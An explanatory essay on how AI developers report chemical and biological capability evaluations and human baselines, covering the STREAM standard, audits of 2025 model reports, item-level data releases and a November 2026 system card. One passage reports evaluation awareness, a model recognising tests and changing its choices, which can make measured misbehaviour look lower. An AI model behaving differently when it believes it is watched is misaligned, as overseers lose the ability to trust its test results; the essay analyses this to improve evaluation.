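STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge in model reports (also called system cards), the documents that developers publish about a new model's testing. It draws on consultation with 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that uses a human baseline must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how it recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain their score is, and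 how their test differed from the model's.

The model report itself has to include all of this, even if somebody else measured the baseline and described it in another paper. Otherwise readers may have to work out that a developer has compared its 2026 model with a group that another laboratory recruited years earlier for a different version of the test.

A developer without a human baseline must explain why and give readers another reference point. It can cite legal obstacles, cost, or evidence that models already score far above experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of "ratcheting" when the reference point is another model. This is the same upward drift that post-AI baselines allow.

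STREAM's baseline items do not include the date of testing. The standard treats human performance as a "more static comparison point" than the best recent AI scores. That is reasonable for experts answering from memory, whose knowledge changes slowly, but less so for people with internet access. In STREAM's example, participants had "unrestricted internet access, excluding AI assistance tools". An evaluator could have written this in 2023 or in 2026, although search engines began to display AI-written answers in between. Evaluators could report the months of testing in one line.

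Other formats cover less of this. *EvalCards* (2025) examines four existing ones and concludes that none fully meets the need. The original 2019 model card doesn't prescribe how to link each capability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring used to measure it. FactSheets documents a whole AI service, which may combine several models, but a reader comparing Claude Fable 5 with a rival would need each model documented separately.

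Governments have begun to write guidance too, but it is voluntary or narrow. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on an initial draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and hopes that evaluators will adopt the practices voluntarily. A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to interpret results. Choosing what to compare a score with is largely a matter of interpretation, so evaluators will need other guidance for it.

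Binding rules mostly concern companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish these policies and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice have to give theirs to the EU AI Office, which may not help outside readers. What counts as a violation in California is still legally unclear. If a company's policy doesn't specify a baseline, it would be hard to show that the company's choice of baseline violated the policy.

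### What audits found

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM's 23 criteria. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report even partly met the other seven.

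Those totals combine the best parts of three reports, and individual tests scored lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its model but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers of the three reports therefore couldn't check whether the gap between model and experts was larger than the margin of error.

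Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how dangerous it might be. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. These scores already existed, so Google DeepMind could have included them with little effort.

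But Reed and colleagues disclose that this repair has its own mismatch. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to a question, while the model had to choose only one. The harder format probably lowered the experts' score, so the chart overstates the model's performance relative to theirs.

The test's format affected how o3 compared with its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used the easier, single-answer format and reported 59% for both models. In the harder format, which the test's creators recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a 9-point improvement that didn't appear in the easier format. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may explain part of the drop in both scores. The creators published their recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

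The three companies also could not have followed STREAM, because it did not appear until August 2025. The audit therefore measures voluntary disclosure, not compliance with a rule. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed, so typical practice at the time was probably worse. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. A similar audit of late-2026 reports would show whether that has continued.

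Safety policies scored lower in an assessment by Stelling and colleagues, which rated those of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry, and the audit did not check whether companies follow their written commitments.

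Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. A stated tolerance would work like a frozen baseline, because outsiders could see when a company moved away from it. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without clear justification. Without a log of changes, a reader can't easily tell a sensible update from a lower standard.

### Releasing the answers to individual questions

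Readers who have the results for each question can check a comparison and recalculate it, for example without faulty questions or with only the tasks that both systems attempted. Evaluators produce these data in every test but routinely discard them after calculating the total, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but omits how many tasks each score covers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

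If A is Astra's score on all 122 tasks and x its average score on the nine, then:

Astra's score on the shared 113 tasks = (122 × A − 9 × x) ÷ 113

Suppose Fable 5.2 scored 50% and Astra 55.5%. Astra's lead on the shared tasks would be 2 points if it got full marks on the nine tasks that only it was tested on, and almost 10 if it got nothing on them. With the same 5.5-point gap in overall scores, Astra would stay ahead in every case as long as it scored above about 31% overall, so the mismatch probably doesn't change who won. If scores for each task were available, readers could calculate the lead on the shared tasks directly.

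Those scores wouldn't account for another difference, the models' reasoning settings. OpenAI ran Astra at "xhigh" and compared it with Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. OpenAI also advertised that Astra cost only 5% as much, but Fable 5.2 might have scored nearly as well at a cheaper setting. Checking that would require running Fable 5.2 at that setting.

Results for each question can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose two models attempt the same 200 tasks, b is the number that only the first solves and c the number that only the second solves. Then:

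gap = (b − c) ÷ 200

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200

If one model solves 110 of 200 tasks and another solves 100, the gap is 5 percentage points. A reader who has only the totals, and treats the two results as independent, would calculate a standard error of about 5 points and could not rule out chance. If the published results also show that the first model solved 14 tasks the second did not, and the second solved 4 the first did not, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

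To show that such releases are feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. It stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received and records the model's settings, so readers can see whether two models were tested under the same conditions. If every model had answered every question once, there would be about 71 million answers, so the collection covers at most 15% of the possible model-question pairs. Coverage also varies by dataset, with results for only 11 models on some and 252 on others.

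The most common objection is contamination, since developers can train on published questions. An evaluator could keep the wording private and release only which numbered questions each model solved. Outsiders could still do both calculations above, but they couldn't look for faulty questions. Releasing people's answers to individual questions would also be useful, because evaluators need them to link an old human baseline to a new one.

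### Reading a system card from November 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 compares the model with both people and older models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of these comparisons, which is with work done without AI. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, and 13 of 16 participants in one tally and 14 of 16 in another considered it impossible in 16 hours.

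The card also covers evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness influenced a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

| Detail | Work without AI | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
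| Source of the baseline | Graders' and participants' opinions | Three named older models |
| Measured or estimated | Estimated | Measured, with scores from an AI judge |
| Limit or scoring rule | 16 hours | At least 6 on a scale of 1 to 10 |
| Result against other baselines | Not answerable from these figures | An increase of 7, 8 or 11 points |
| Margin of error | Not answerable from these figures | Not answerable from these percentages |

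The estimate of unaided work is the weaker baseline. The estimated 15 working days are 120 hours at eight hours a day, so finishing in 16 hours would be a 7.5-fold speed-up. If people without AI needed only eight days, the speed-up would be fourfold. Developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so opinions about unaided work can't replace a control group. The estimate also doesn't measure what Mythos 5.2 adds for someone who already uses Mythos 5.1.

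The comparison with older models is easier to judge, but it affects how to read the card's other results. If a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does, a rise in awareness from 32% to 43% of tests lowers measured misbehaviour from 7.4% to 6.6%, although the model behaves no better in either kind of test. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much of any improvement over older models is real.

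### The limits of disclosure

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A sample question about a dangerous virus might help an attacker, and prompting methods can be commercially valuable. STREAM lets a developer leave hazardous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, as they do with the redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic. But these reasons rarely justify leaving out basic facts about a baseline, such as the month of the test, the number of experts and their hourly pay, which would hardly help an attacker.

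Evaluators can reasonably decline to run every alternative because another group of specialists may be unaffordable, but cost is a poor reason not to describe the group they did use. STREAM includes a three-page template for doing so, and Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill some gaps by summarising a benchmark's original paper.

Complete disclosure doesn't improve a weak baseline. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A developer could compare its model with four tired students, fully describe their qualifications, pay and time limit, and earn full credit on those items. Specialists would notice the weak comparison, but many other readers would see only the headline result.

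Readers also can't verify which alternatives an evaluator considered. A company could describe its comparison group truthfully but never mention two less convenient ones. As with baseline updates, the remedy is to commit to the choice before the test and to specify in advance which results would change the company's conclusion. None of the three reports in the 2025 audit concretely specified such results.
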